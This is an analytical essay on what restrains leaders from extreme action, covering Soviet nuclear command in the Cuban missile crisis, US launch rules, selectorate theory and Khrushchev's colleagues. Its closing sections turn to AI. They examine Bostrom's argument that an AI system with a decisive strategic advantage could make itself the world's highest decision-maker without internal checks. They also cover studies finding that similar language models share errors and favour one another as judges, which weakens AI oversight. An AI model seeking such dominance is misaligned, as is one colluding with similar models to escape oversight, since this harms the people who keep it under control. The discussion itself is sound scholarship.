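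Sources conflict on whether the commander of Soviet forces in Cuba had permission to use tactical nuclear weapons. On 8 September 1962 the Defence Ministry drafted an order letting him use them against an American attack if he could not reach Moscow, but the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed it. General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the deployment, said in 1992 that Malinovsky had given commanders the same permission orally. However, *Memorandum, Malinovsky and Zakharov to Commander of Group of Soviet Forces* (Malinovsky and Zakharov, 1962), also dated 8 September, reserved the decision to use Soviet forces in combat to the government in Moscow.

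On the night of 22 October the Soviet leadership, the Presidium, met to wait for Kennedy's televised speech. Rough notes of the meeting, held by the National Security Archive, include a proposal to use tactical nuclear weapons if the Americans landed from the air, but to hold back the strategic ones until further orders. Malinovsky suggested waiting until one in the morning, in case an early instruction gave the Americans grounds for using nuclear weapons. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 60* (1962) summarizes the outcome as a postponement. That day Malinovsky told Pliyev to prepare to repel an invasion with all his forces except the missile division and the nuclear warheads.

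*The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations* (Kramer, 1995) reports that on 26 October Pliyev told Moscow he had decided to move warheads closer to the missiles, and asked for authority to prepare the tactical weapons for launch if American troops invaded. Moscow rejected both. The next day, in *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, Malinovsky (1962) "categorically" confirmed that Pliyev could not use nuclear weapons of any kind without orders from Moscow, and told him to acknowledge receipt.

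Kramer concludes that Pliyev never had the authority. The Archive thinks that commanders in the field believed they had it, because otherwise Moscow would have had less reason to forbid use so firmly. The telegram fits either reading. Its wording confirms an existing ban, which supports Kramer, but Moscow probably would not have needed to repeat the ban if it had trusted everyone to know it, which supports the Archive. Pliyev's request suggests that by 26 October he did not think he was free to act, but it is weaker evidence of what he had believed in September.

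A ban from Moscow would not have physically prevented a launch. Kramer notes that the weapons had no technical locks, but that Pliyev would have needed the cooperation of troops all along the chain of command, partly because the warheads were stored apart from the missiles. Those troops could have refused him, but they might not have wanted to during an American invasion, with their own lives at risk. The Archive thinks they would in all likelihood have used the weapons in their first salvo.

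### Two officers at the bottom, one president at the top

The United States requires agreement between the officers who launch nuclear missiles, but the president can order a launch alone. Officers at the Pentagon confirm that the caller is the president but have no formal role in judging his reasons. In an underground control centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers check the order against codes they hold and must turn their keys together. The keyholes are too far apart for one person to reach both. This two-person rule protects against a rogue or disturbed officer.

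Two officers who can each refuse might look like two vetoes over nuclear war. The missile force has enough redundancy to prevent that. Five control centres are linked to each squadron of fifty missiles, and orders from any two are normally enough to launch them. Suppose that each officer has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that a given centre fails to act is then

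1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent

To stop the squadron, though, at least four of the five centres must fail to act, and the chance of that is

5 · 0.19⁴ · 0.81 + 0.19⁵ ≈ 0.6 per cent

The designers wanted the force to work even after an enemy had destroyed some of the centres, so it can also work after some of the crews have refused.

A secretary of defense is better placed to interfere, because he deals with the president directly and can delay without openly refusing. Melvin Laird, who held the post from 1969 to 1973, seems to have done this to Richard Nixon. After North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in April 1969, Laird suspended similar flights over a wide area, and they did not resume for several weeks. Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, complained about this in his memoirs. In September 1970, Palestinian guerrillas hijacked several airliners and took some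 to Jordan. Nixon reportedly ordered air attacks on the guerrillas, but Laird replied that the weather was too bad, and the attacks never took place.

Neither episode involved nuclear weapons. The first is better documented, and Kissinger had no reason to invent a delay that showed how little control he had. The second depends largely on later recollections, including Laird's own, and the story makes Laird look good. Nixon also often gave angry orders that his staff expected him to forget. If he did not repeat this one when the weather cleared, Laird may have given him time to reconsider, which is a milder restraint than blocking something he was determined to do.

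In the better-known case, as people usually tell it, Nixon's defense secretary, James Schlesinger, feared that the president was unstable in the days before Nixon resigned on 9 August 1974. He reportedly told the chairman of the Joint Chiefs that commanders should check with Schlesinger before acting on any unusual order from the White House. In some versions, they could also check with Kissinger, by then secretary of state. Newspapers carried the story within weeks, and Schlesinger later confirmed its substance. But no written instruction has come to light, and the early reports were about military orders that bypassed the normal chain of command, not specifically about a nuclear launch.

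Schlesinger had no legal power to give himself a veto. His instruction would have worked only if an officer who had just confirmed the president's identity then chose to telephone someone else. Nixon never ordered a nuclear strike, so nobody knows what the officer would have done. There is also no good evidence that Nixon wanted to use nuclear weapons that August, so the case does not meet even the first requirement for restraint.

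### Why refusal may fail

Armed forces train people to obey and remove those who seem likely not to. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to be a Minuteman launch officer, asked how he could know that an order to launch had come from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him, since an enemy might doubt a nuclear threat if launch crews had to be convinced before they acted. But this practice leaves launch crews made up of the people least likely to ask Hering's question.

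Military law allows service members to refuse an illegal order. In 2017 Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded the American nuclear forces, told a Senate committee that this applied to nuclear orders too. When a senator asked what would happen after a commander objected, he said he did not know. Officers also have only minutes to decide, and lawyers have usually reviewed the standard attack options beforehand, so an officer ordered to carry out one of them would have little obvious ground for calling it illegal.

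No crew has received a real order since 1945, so nobody knows how often crews would refuse one. Their obedience in drills shows that they know the procedure, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do if they believed millions of people were about to die.

Subordinates can also be more aggressive than their leaders, and then their independence makes war more likely. Pliyev wanted looser rules than Moscow would give him. The Soviet generals who had the U-2 shot down on 27 October broke instructions that, according to Kramer, allowed fire only at attacking aircraft. John Peterson, who served on the American destroyer *Beale*, recalled that his crew resented having to use practice charges against B-59 and packed hand grenades into toilet-roll tubes, which held the pins in place until the cardboard fell apart near the hull. Drent, however, writes that destroyers routinely signalled with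 grenades, which were about as powerful as the practice charges. If Peterson is right, a few sailors who disliked a cautious order helped to convince Savitsky that he was at war.

Keeping a crisis under control often requires many people to obey an order to hold back. The risk that someone disobeys grows with the number of people under the order, just as the risk of war grows with the number of officials who can each start one alone. If twenty crews each independently have a 5 per cent chance of breaking such an order, the chance that at least one does is about 64 per cent.

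Kramer argues that the crisis led Moscow to want technical locks on its nuclear weapons as well as strict rules. The United States was already fitting coded locks to some of its weapons in Europe. Such a lock stops an officer from firing without the code, whatever he thinks of his orders, but it does not stop a leader who has the code and a crew willing to use it.

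## Selectorate theory and the fear of losing office

A leader with the launch codes and an obedient crew may still hold back because he fears losing office. Voters can vote him out after a disastrous war, and colleagues can depose him. Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, James Morrow, Randolph Siverson and Alastair Smith developed in the 1990s, tries to explain which leaders have most to fear. This restraint depends on the leader expecting punishment later, whereas a veto stops him before he acts.

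### Why supporters stay loyal

In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) describe every political system by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate, S, is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. In a modern democracy this is the voters, and in a one-party state it may be the party's members. The winning coalition, W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office.

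Leaders keep this support by providing two kinds of goods. Public goods, such as national security and the rule of law, benefit everyone in the country. Private goods, such as bribes and monopolies, go only to people the leader picks. Suppose a leader has $1,000, which could buy a public good worth $20 to each citizen. If she needs ten supporters, she can give each of them $100 instead, and they will prefer the money. If she needs 100, she can give each only $10, and they will prefer the public good. Leaders with large coalitions therefore rely more on public goods.

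The number of supporters also affects how loyal they are. Suppose that a leader divides 1,000 units equally among W supporters, and that a rival asks one of them to defect. The rival may promise him a place in the next coalition, but once in power can choose anyone in the selectorate. The defector's chance of a place is W/S, and a place is worth 1,000/W, so he can expect

(W/S) · (1,000/W) = 1,000/S

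With a selectorate of 10,000, that comes to 0.1 units whatever the size of the coalition.

| | W = 10 | W = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A supporter's share if he stays | 100 | 0.2 |
| Chance of a place under the rival | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Expected share if he defects | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A supporter in the small coalition would lose almost everything by defecting. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors call the resulting attachment to the leader the loyalty norm. It is strongest where W is small and S is large, as in many dictatorships.

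Now suppose the leader loses a war, and keeping her in office would leave every supporter 0.15 units worse off. Members of the small coalition still get 99.85 by staying, so they keep supporting her. Members of the large coalition get only 0.05, half of what they could expect from the rival, so they desert her.

This works only if the failure is small compared with the supporters' rewards. Ten cronies will overlook a lost border war, but they would lose their homes and perhaps their lives in a nuclear war that destroyed their capital. Supporters who foresaw that would have reason to stop the leader, even in the smallest coalition.

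### What the full model adds

In the full model, the leader can keep whatever she does not spend, and the rival can offer to spend everything he has in his first period in power. A supporter thinking of defecting has to weigh this one large payment against the risk of being excluded from every later coalition.

Let R be the leader's total resources and m the amount she spends. Let v(m) be what a coalition member gets from the best mix of goods that m can buy, and u(m) what he would get from the public part alone. Finally, let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight he gives to the next period compared with this one. Leaving aside personal ties, the leader keeps his support by spending just enough that

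(1 − δW/S) · v(m) = (1 − δ) · v(R) + δ(1 − W/S) · u(m)

The formula is easier to follow if all goods are private. Then u(m) is zero and v(m) is m/W, so

m = R · (1 − δ) / (1 − δW/S)

With 1,000 units, a selectorate of 10,000 and δ = 0.9, a leader with ten supporters has to spend about 100 units to stay in office and can keep 900. A leader with 5,000 supporters has to spend about 182. Public goods weaken her position further, because supporters who lose their place in the coalition still enjoy them and so have less to fear from a change of leader.

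Surprisingly, the theory implies that patient supporters receive less. They care more about future rewards, which only the incumbent can guarantee, so she can give them less now.

W/S rests on the assumption that supporters do not know whom the rival will favour once he is in power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model this uncertainty by giving each member of the selectorate a personal or ideological affinity with the rival that nobody learns until he takes office. The assumption is plausible when the rival is an outsider, but much less so in a committee whose members have worked with him for years.

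The incumbent also always survives in this version of the model, so the model does not directly show that small coalitions forgive failure. Its designers reach that conclusion through an extra step that they call speculation. A leader who has kept 900 units can use some to pay off her supporters in a crisis, while one who has had to spend more has less in reserve.

### From survival in office to war

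In *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (1999) used the theory to explain the democratic peace, a set of eight patterns, the main one being that democracies fight other kinds of states but rarely each other. They argued that leaders with large coalitions start only wars they expect to win, and put more resources into winning them.

The example of 1,000 units shows why leaders with large coalitions would try harder. If a leader spends the whole sum on a war instead of on private rewards, each of ten supporters gives up 100 units, but each of 5,000 gives up only 0.2. A member of the large coalition therefore prefers the extra effort as long as victory is worth more than 0.2 units to him. A leader with ten supporters may be safer if she pays them and accepts defeat.

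A similar calculation applies to starting a war. Suppose that victory is worth *b* to a leader, fighting costs *c*, and holding office is worth *h*. He wins with probability *p*, and if he loses, he has a probability *d* of losing office as a result. He gains by attacking if

p · b − c > (1 − p) · d · h

which means that his chance of winning must be greater than

(c + d · h) / (b + d · h)

Let *b* be 10, *c* be 1 and *h* be 20. Suppose a dictator's supporters would almost certainly forgive a defeat, so *d*, his chance of losing office after one, is 5 per cent. He will attack if his chance of winning is above about 18 per cent. A leader whose *d* is 80 per cent will attack only if the chance of winning is above about 65 per cent.

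When the chance of victory is between 18 and 65 per cent, fear of losing office restrains only the second leader. Above 65 per cent, both attack. At 98 per cent, the second leader expects a net gain of 8.8 from fighting, against an expected loss of 0.32 from the small risk to his job. The theory therefore predicts that leaders with large coalitions will be selective about wars, but gives no reason to expect them to abstain. An overwhelming advantage that could be used with little loss should weaken or remove the restraint.

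This limits what the theory can explain about extreme action. The American nuclear monopoly was not an advantage of this kind, since planners did not expect a quick or easy victory. American restraint in those years is therefore compatible with the theory, but that does not show that fear of voters caused it. Foreign deaths also matter to a leader only if the leader's supporters mind them, so a democratic public that was indifferent to the victims would not punish a leader for a successful massacre.

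Fear of losing office can even push a leader towards using force. The calculation above assumes that he is safe if he does nothing, but sometimes he would lose his job by not acting. Kennedy was in that position in October 1962, after he had publicly promised to act against offensive weapons in Cuba. A leader who already expects to lose office has even less to lose by gambling.

### Testing the theory on wars and budgets

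The fit between the theory and the eight patterns is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors built the theory to explain those patterns. They later tested five new predictions on data for up to about 140 states between 1816 and 1993. When victory was not overwhelmingly likely, leaders with large coalitions were more reluctant to fight than leaders with small ones. The odds of victory made no such difference to leaders with small coalitions. Large-coalition leaders were also choosier about wars than about lesser disputes, as expected if a lost war is more likely to end a career. These results support the prediction that large-coalition leaders are selective about wars. They also point to a worrying limit on that restraint, since the reluctance concerned wars with uncertain outcomes.

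Other evidence confirms that democracies try harder in war but supports a different explanation. *Defense effort and institutional theories of democratic peace and victory* (2007) compares how much countries spend on defence and how many soldiers they keep. In peacetime, democracies spend less than other states and keep fewer soldiers relative to their population, but in wartime they make a greater effort. When the components of democracy are analysed separately, political competition best explains the difference. Constraints on the executive are also associated with greater wartime effort, but there is little evidence that a large winning coalition is.

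That finding matters because competition and coalition size are easy to confuse, since a government that faces a strong opposition usually also needs many votes. If competition is what makes leaders try harder, what matters may be that a rival is ready to exploit a failure and take over, regardless of how many supporters the leader needs.

The broadest criticism concerned the statistics in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the book in which the same four researchers set out the theory at length. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, pointed out that the book based its measures of W and S on common measures of democracy. W could take only five values and S only three. W had a correlation of about 0.8 with democracy, so any apparent effect of coalition size might be an effect of something else about democracies.

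Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors knew this and tried to control for democracy. But they included in their equations only the part of a country's democracy score that coalition size could not predict. This gave coalition size all the credit for whatever the two had in common. In one simplified test on public spending, Clarke and Stone showed that the estimated effect of coalition size was 7.76 both with this control and with no control for democracy.

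Proper controls often changed the results. In a fuller version of the spending test, the original method estimated the effect of coalition size at 2.32, meaning that leaders with larger coalitions spent more. When Clarke and Stone replaced the adjusted scores for democracy and national income with the unadjusted ones, the estimate became −4.47, meaning that such leaders spent less. Of the 70 results they re-examined, 28 were no longer statistically significant and five were significant in the opposite direction. The original method had exaggerated the effect of coalition size in 64 of the 70.

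The results on war were among those that changed direction. They came from a chapter that treated peace as a public good that governments provide, so they concern whether countries with large coalitions fight less overall. A leader who chose his wars carefully could still fight many of them if he had many weak enemies. The criticism therefore weakens the claim that large coalitions bring peace more than the claim that they make leaders selective about which wars they fight.

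According to the same article, the book's measure of W had a correlation of 0.99 with its measure of W/S, which makes the loyalty norm hard to test. In theory, W determines whether leaders provide public or private goods, while W/S determines how willing supporters are to defect. With data like these, researchers could hardly tell the two effects apart.

In *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) accepted the criticism of their method but not the conclusion that coalition size made no difference. In new tests that controlled directly for other elements of democracy, coalition size had the predicted effect on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits, and it explained more of the variation than those other elements did for 25 of them. These results are a substantial answer to the criticism about what leaders provide for their people, but they support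 the theory's account of war only indirectly, because a leader who needs to provide good public policy might not see a winnable war as bad policy.

Arena and Nicoletti (2014) later criticized the model's logic in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*. They built simpler models with the same core assumptions and got different results. They argue that the theory clearly predicts the democratic peace only with a few peculiar modelling choices that the core assumptions do not justify. They also argue that it does not clearly predict that leaders with large coalitions will rely on public goods. Such leaders may be more likely to provide club goods, which benefit a whole group of supporters and exclude everyone else.

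Arena and Nicoletti keep coalition size at the centre of their revised theory. But the revision matters for extreme action, because a leader who provides public goods has to consider what a war would do to the whole country. One who provides club goods might favour a war that benefited his own supporters and harmed other citizens.

### Dictators whose colleagues can remove them

Selectorate theory groups most dictatorships together because their leaders need few supporters. Jessica Weeks argues in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) that these regimes differ a great deal. Some dictators answer to insiders who can hold them responsible for a foreign policy failure, while others have become too powerful for anyone to remove. Whether the insiders are civilians or officers also matters, because officers tend to be less sceptical of military force.

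She developed the argument in her 2014 book *Dictators at War and Peace*, which distinguishes four types of regime. The table follows Reiter, Downes and colleagues' (2016) account of the book in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7*.

| Type | Leader | Can insiders remove him? | Starting disputes | After losing a war | Weeks's cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Civilian | Yes, civilians can | About as often as democracies | Loses office about as often as democratic leaders | North Vietnam; the Soviet Union under Khrushchev |
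| Junta | Officer | Yes, officers can | More often than democracies | Loses office about as often as democratic leaders | Argentina in the early 1980s; Japan between the wars |
| Boss | Civilian | No | More often than democracies | Much more likely to survive | Iraq under Saddam Hussein; the Soviet Union under Stalin |
| Strongman | Officer | No | More often than democracies, and slightly more than bosses | Much more likely to survive | |

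Machine regimes also won their wars and lesser disputes about as often as democracies did, while bosses and strongmen lost more often. We would expect this if leaders who can lose their jobs choose their fights carefully. A handful of colleagues may therefore restrain a leader as well as an electorate can, if they can act together against him.

The two Soviet cases show the difference from selectorate theory most clearly. Stalin and Khrushchev led the same party under much the same formal rules, so the sizes of the winning coalition and the selectorate barely explain why Stalin was safer. Stalin had killed or terrorized the people who might have removed him. Khrushchev's colleagues were still alive and met him regularly, and some of them had already tried to depose him.

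Differences in accountability may not be the only reason bosses and strongmen start more disputes. Weeks argues that leaders of such regimes also tend to rise because of personal traits that make them more willing to use force. A leader who took power by violence may be aggressive whether or not anyone can punish him. Comparing regime types therefore cannot show on its own how much of the difference comes from accountability.

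The roundtable reviewers raised other difficulties. Alexander Downes objected that Weeks treats the civilian leaders of machines as answerable only to other civilians, although armies often overthrow civilian governments. Such a leader might start a war because his generals would remove him for refusing. Downes cites imperial Japan, Germany before the First World War and Egypt in 1967 as cases where the army's independence mattered. Alex Weisiger suggested that Communist ideology might explain some of the results, and pointed out that the Persian Gulf monarchies fit none of the four types well.

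Hein Goemans has argued that the risk of losing office should be separated from what happens to a leader afterward. Two leaders who are equally likely to be removed can have very different reasons to fear it. A president who loses an election usually returns to private life, but a deposed dictator may face prison or execution.

More recent research also complicates the link between military rule and aggression. Military governments are more likely to emerge and last in countries that face threats to their territory, and such countries get into more conflicts anyway. Once researchers account for these threats, military rule is no longer associated with starting conflicts. Some of this research suggests that civilian dictatorships are more prone to conflict than military ones, so Weeks's distinction between leaders who can and cannot lose office looks better supported than her distinction between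 civilians and officers.

### Khrushchev's colleagues in October 1962

Khrushchev's withdrawal from Cuba looks like a good test of these ideas, because his colleagues did remove him two years later. In June 1957, seven of the eleven full members of the Presidium, the party's leading committee, had already tried to depose him. He insisted that only the much larger Central Committee could dismiss the party's leader, and it took his side. By 1962, he knew his colleagues might try again, and they knew they would need the Central Committee's support.

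W and S are hard to determine in this system. The Central Committee had about 175 full members. If 88 of them formed the winning coalition and the selectorate was the party's roughly ten million members, W/S was below 1 in 100,000, and Khrushchev's supporters should have been extremely loyal. If only the Central Committee really chose the leader, W/S was about a half, and their loyalty should have been weak. Choosing the second figure because we know Khrushchev fell would be fitting the theory to the result.

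The Presidium could have outvoted Khrushchev during the crisis, but the surviving notes of its meetings show no attempt to do so. Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol* (1962) records that at the session of 25 October Khrushchev himself proposed removing the medium-range missiles in return for an American promise not to attack Cuba. He wanted to avoid a fight because "if we fire, they will also fire". Everyone present supported him. A summary of a second official's notes from that day, also at the Wilson Center Digital Archive, adds that he decided to call home the ships at sea with longer-range missiles.

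On 27 October the Presidium discussed the terms again. According to notes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, somebody asked whether they had made a mistake, and the answer was that they could assess this later. The notes do not attribute either remark. The demand about Turkey came from the same discussion, along with the comment that if the Americans also gave up their bases in Turkey and Pakistan, "then we will end up victorious". All the members again backed Khrushchev.

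By the next day Khrushchev had agreed to dismantle the missiles. The meeting notes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive show him dictating letters to Kennedy and Castro and record no objection. He also told his colleagues that he had ordered a retaliatory strike in case the Americans attacked.

This unanimity is weak evidence of what the members privately thought. Leonid Brezhnev, Mikhail Suslov, Dmitry Polyansky and Alexander Shelepin all attended the session of 25 October and took part in removing Khrushchev two years later. Soviet leaders seldom disagreed openly in such meetings, and a note-taker might not have recorded any dissent. But a threat to depose Khrushchev would have needed some preparation in the Central Committee, and historians have found no good evidence of any in those two weeks.

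There does seem to have been a disagreement on the night of 22 October, before anyone proposed a withdrawal. According to the abstract of Fursenko's *Night session of the presidium of the Central Committee, 22-23 October 1962*, Anastas Mikoyan, one of the longest-serving members of the Presidium, calmed Khrushchev and discredited the forceful arguments of Malinovsky, the defence minister. According to the abstract, it is doubtful that the crisis could have ended well without him. That is a large claim, since Khrushchev had his own strong reasons to avoid a war. If Mikoyan did make the difference, he did so by persuading Khrushchev as an adviser, as McNamara may have done in Washington, and not by threatening Khrushchev's hold on office.

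Some of what Khrushchev told the Presidium could reflect worry about his standing. On 25 October he said that removing the missiles was neither capitulation nor cowardice, and he listed the benefits the deployment had brought. A leader who did not fear his colleagues might not have justified himself so carefully. But Khrushchev would also have to explain the retreat to Castro, the Chinese and the rest of the world, and the same arguments would help there too.

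If Khrushchev was worried about his colleagues, the worry probably made a settlement harder. They could punish him for a humiliating retreat as well as for an attack, and his best protection against being blamed for a retreat was to win a concession. The public demand about Turkey was a way to get one, but it also increased what the United States would have to give up for a settlement, on the most dangerous day of the crisis. Fear of an American attack and of nuclear war, which the notes record directly, explains the withdrawal better than fear of his colleagues does.

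Fear of his colleagues did not stop Khrushchev from sending missiles to Cuba. The Presidium approved the plan in May 1962, although Mikoyan had doubts. Weeks classifies the Soviet Union as a machine, the kind of dictatorship that should be cautious, yet it took one of the greatest gambles of the Cold War. One case does not refute a statistical tendency, but most of the disputes used to establish that tendency were far less dangerous than this one. Collective approval may also have made the gamble safer for Khrushchev, because colleagues who had endorsed the plan could not easily blame him alone.

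### Cuba and his removal in 1964

Khrushchev stayed in office for two years after withdrawing the missiles from Cuba. Within a month of the withdrawal, he pushed through a reorganization that split the party's regional branches into separate sections for industry and agriculture. This suggests that the withdrawal had not seriously weakened him at home.

Khrushchev's colleagues removed him on 13 and 14 October 1964, after Brezhnev and others had secured the Central Committee's support. They publicly attributed his retirement to age and health. At the Presidium's meeting, Shelepin criticized his handling of the Cuban missile crisis, and a long draft indictment, usually attributed to Polyansky, charged him with taking the world to the edge of nuclear war and then having to accept American terms. But Suslov, who presented the case to the Central Committee, concentrated on Khrushchev's domestic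 policies and his habit of making decisions without consulting anyone.

Khrushchev's policies had visibly failed. The 1963 harvest was so bad that the Soviet Union had to buy grain abroad. The policies had also threatened the careers of the people whose support he needed. New party rules in 1961 required regular turnover in party committees, and the split of the regional branches left many local party secretaries with half their territory. In the terms of selectorate theory, he was attacking his own coalition's private goods. Brezhnev reversed both measures and promised officials secure jobs.

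The theory explains some of what happened. A small coalition forgave Khrushchev a foreign policy failure in 1962, then turned on him when he put its members' own rewards at risk. The theory explains less well how they removed him. Officials who joined the plot had known Brezhnev for years and could agree beforehand on who would keep which post, rather than gambling on one chance in thousands of a place under an unknown rival.

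Losing office had also become less dangerous for Soviet leaders. After Stalin's death, Khrushchev and his colleagues had the secret police chief Lavrenty Beria shot. But the men who tried to depose Khrushchev in 1957 survived, and Vyacheslav Molotov, the most prominent of them, became ambassador to Mongolia. Khrushchev himself later retired on a pension and spent his last years dictating his memoirs. A leader who could expect such treatment in October 1962 had much less to fear from his colleagues than from a nuclear war.

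## The argument that a single AI system would lack these restraints

Khrushchev's colleagues could depose him, and he needed officers who would carry out his orders. Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a powerful AI system might not depend on anyone in this way. He meant a system with a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world. Such a system could make itself the world's highest decision-maker, and Bostrom thought it more likely to do so than a group of people with the same lead.

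The part of his argument that concerns internal division has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Internal division helped to keep states with a decisive advantage from using it.
2. A single AI system would have no comparable division.
3. An AI system with such an advantage, and a motive to use it, would therefore be less restrained than a state in the same position.

Bostrom treated division as one of several restraints that an AI might lack, so he could give up the first premise and keep much of his conclusion.

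### Why human groups hold back

Bostrom's historical example is the American nuclear monopoly, which he called only vaguely analogous. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, the mathematician John von Neumann and other prominent people wanted the United States to threaten or launch a first strike. Instead, in 1946 it offered the Baruch Plan, under which an international agency would have controlled nuclear technology and the permanent members of the Security Council would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin refused because the other members could then have outvoted the Soviet Union.

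Human groups hold back partly because most people and governments value extra resources less as they gain more. Bostrom's example is that a state would not normally risk all its territory for a 10 per cent chance of ten times as much. If it valued territory in proportion to its size, the gamble would be exactly fair, since 0.1 · 10 = 1, and slightly better odds would make it attractive. If it valued territory by the square root of its size, it would need a chance of success above

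1 / √10 ≈ 32 per cent

An AI's goals might not make it this cautious. People also refuse some acts whatever the consequences, settle for results that are good enough, or do what they think their role requires. And they know that revolutions often disappoint those who start them, while a system far more intelligent than any human might be less uncertain about how one would turn out.

Bostrom wrote that a single unified agent would not have the internal coordination problem that conspirators face. Suppose 100 people are in a position to seize power. Sixty of them could do so and exclude the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then exclude twenty-five more, and twenty of the thirty-five could exclude another fifteen. If everyone had an equal chance of ending up in the final twenty, each would have a four-in-five chance of losing out, so each has a reason to leave the existing rules alone.

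He also argued that, even with a nuclear monopoly, conquering the world by nuclear war would have done almost unthinkable harm. A state that could disarm every rival easily and without hurting anyone would be much more tempted to do so.

### What the first premise needs from history

To support the first premise, a case would need a decisive advantage, influential people who wanted to use it, and a division within the government that stopped them. Each American case lacks at least one of these. In 1962 the Soviet Union could retaliate, and during the American nuclear monopoly nobody brought Truman a plan for preventive war.

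Fear of a smaller coalition also works differently from the vetoes and arguments in those cases. It restrains people who are about to break the rules about who governs, because the same rules protect them, so Bostrom's example fits coups better than wars. A president can order a war without breaking those rules. If Truman had ordered an atomic attack in 1948, he would still have been president the next day, and his generals would have had no new reason to fear one another.

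In *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, Katja Grace (2014) thought it plausible that the United States could have dominated the world with its bombs, but that it would have been hard for any small group involved to do so. A small group would have needed bomber crews, factories and most of the government. This obstacle does not restrain a president whose government is willing to follow him.

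It is easier to defend the weaker premise that internal division makes a state less likely to use a decisive advantage. Even this is uncertain, because division sometimes made war more likely, as when Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without orders. An AI with no internal rivals would also lack officers who exceed their orders and colleagues who punish a retreat.

Bostrom's assumption of a decisive advantage does strengthen his argument in another way. Such a system would have the means to act and little reason to fear retaliation, so it would lack the two restraints that best explain American caution after 1945. Its own aims might then be its only restraint, unless it was divided internally.

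### When thousands of copies count as one

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits the proof to "an internal OpenAI system". TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents (AI models that work through a task over many steps) worked on it for 88 hours.

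Both descriptions can be right, because one counts systems and the other counts agents. Tsebelis's theory counts only those who can block a change. Even if all 10,000 agents had vetoes, they would count as one veto player if they had the same preferences. This follows from the absorption rule, under which a player whose preferences lie within the others' range adds no obstacle to change.

Small differences between copies would hardly change this. On the earlier scale from no force (0) to full invasion (10), with a status quo of 2, a copy would block a full invasion only if its ideal policy were below 6, because only then would it prefer 2 to 10. If the copies' ideals were not all 9 but ranged from 7 to 10, they would still all agree to invade.

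However, identical copies do not always have identical preferences. Bostrom's 100 conspirators could all have the same character and still fear one another, because each wants a place for himself. Two copies of an AI would likewise want different outcomes if each wanted the resources for itself. Bostrom takes this into account in a later chapter when he discusses Carl Shulman's idea of "superorganisms", groups of digital minds that would sacrifice themselves for their clan. He writes that the members must all be fully committed to a common goal, but need not be copies of one original. Their designers would have to know how to give many agents the same final goal, which he regards as part of the unsolved problem of controlling AI.

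The second premise is therefore less obvious than it looks. If "a single AI system" means one unified agent, the premise is true by definition, but someone would have to show that a particular team of agents fits that description. If it means many copies of one model working together, the premise could be false. The Navier–Stokes work is weak evidence about how such copies would behave, because agents looking for a proof have no obvious reason to want each other to fail. They can disagree about methods, but a computer can check the finished proof. A decision about harming people might divide agents that cooperate well on mathematics.

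### How alike different models are

A team of different models might be more divided than a team of copies. Researchers have studied this mainly by testing whether different language models make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 per cent on the second. Random choices would have matched about 13 per cent of the time on the first and 33 per cent on the second. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed.

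They also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants independently, about 0.3 per cent (0.75²⁰) would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank them, around 20 per cent got none, because the models tended to reject the same people.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for the fact that accurate models agree often simply by being right. Their measure is

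κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

so a value of zero means that two models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. In another test, nine models judged other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones, and all nine favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model's answers 71 per cent correct and those of a large Llama model 67 per cent, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, by 51 per cent to 41.

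Both studies depend on assumptions about how often independent models would agree. Suppose that half the questions are easy and half hard, and that two unrelated models each get 90 per cent of the easy ones and 10 per cent of the hard ones right. Each is right half the time overall, so a calculation that ignores difficulty predicts that they will be right or wrong together on 50 per cent of questions. The true figure is

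0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the leaderboard data in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. When they allowed for each question's difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, which can hide real similarity. When they included only OpenAI's models, the models looked almost unrelated, because the method attributed their shared mistakes to hard questions. The similarity emerged as they added models from other companies. In the larger and more varied data set, models clustered by origin rather than by accuracy or subject strengths, so some of the similarity there was real.

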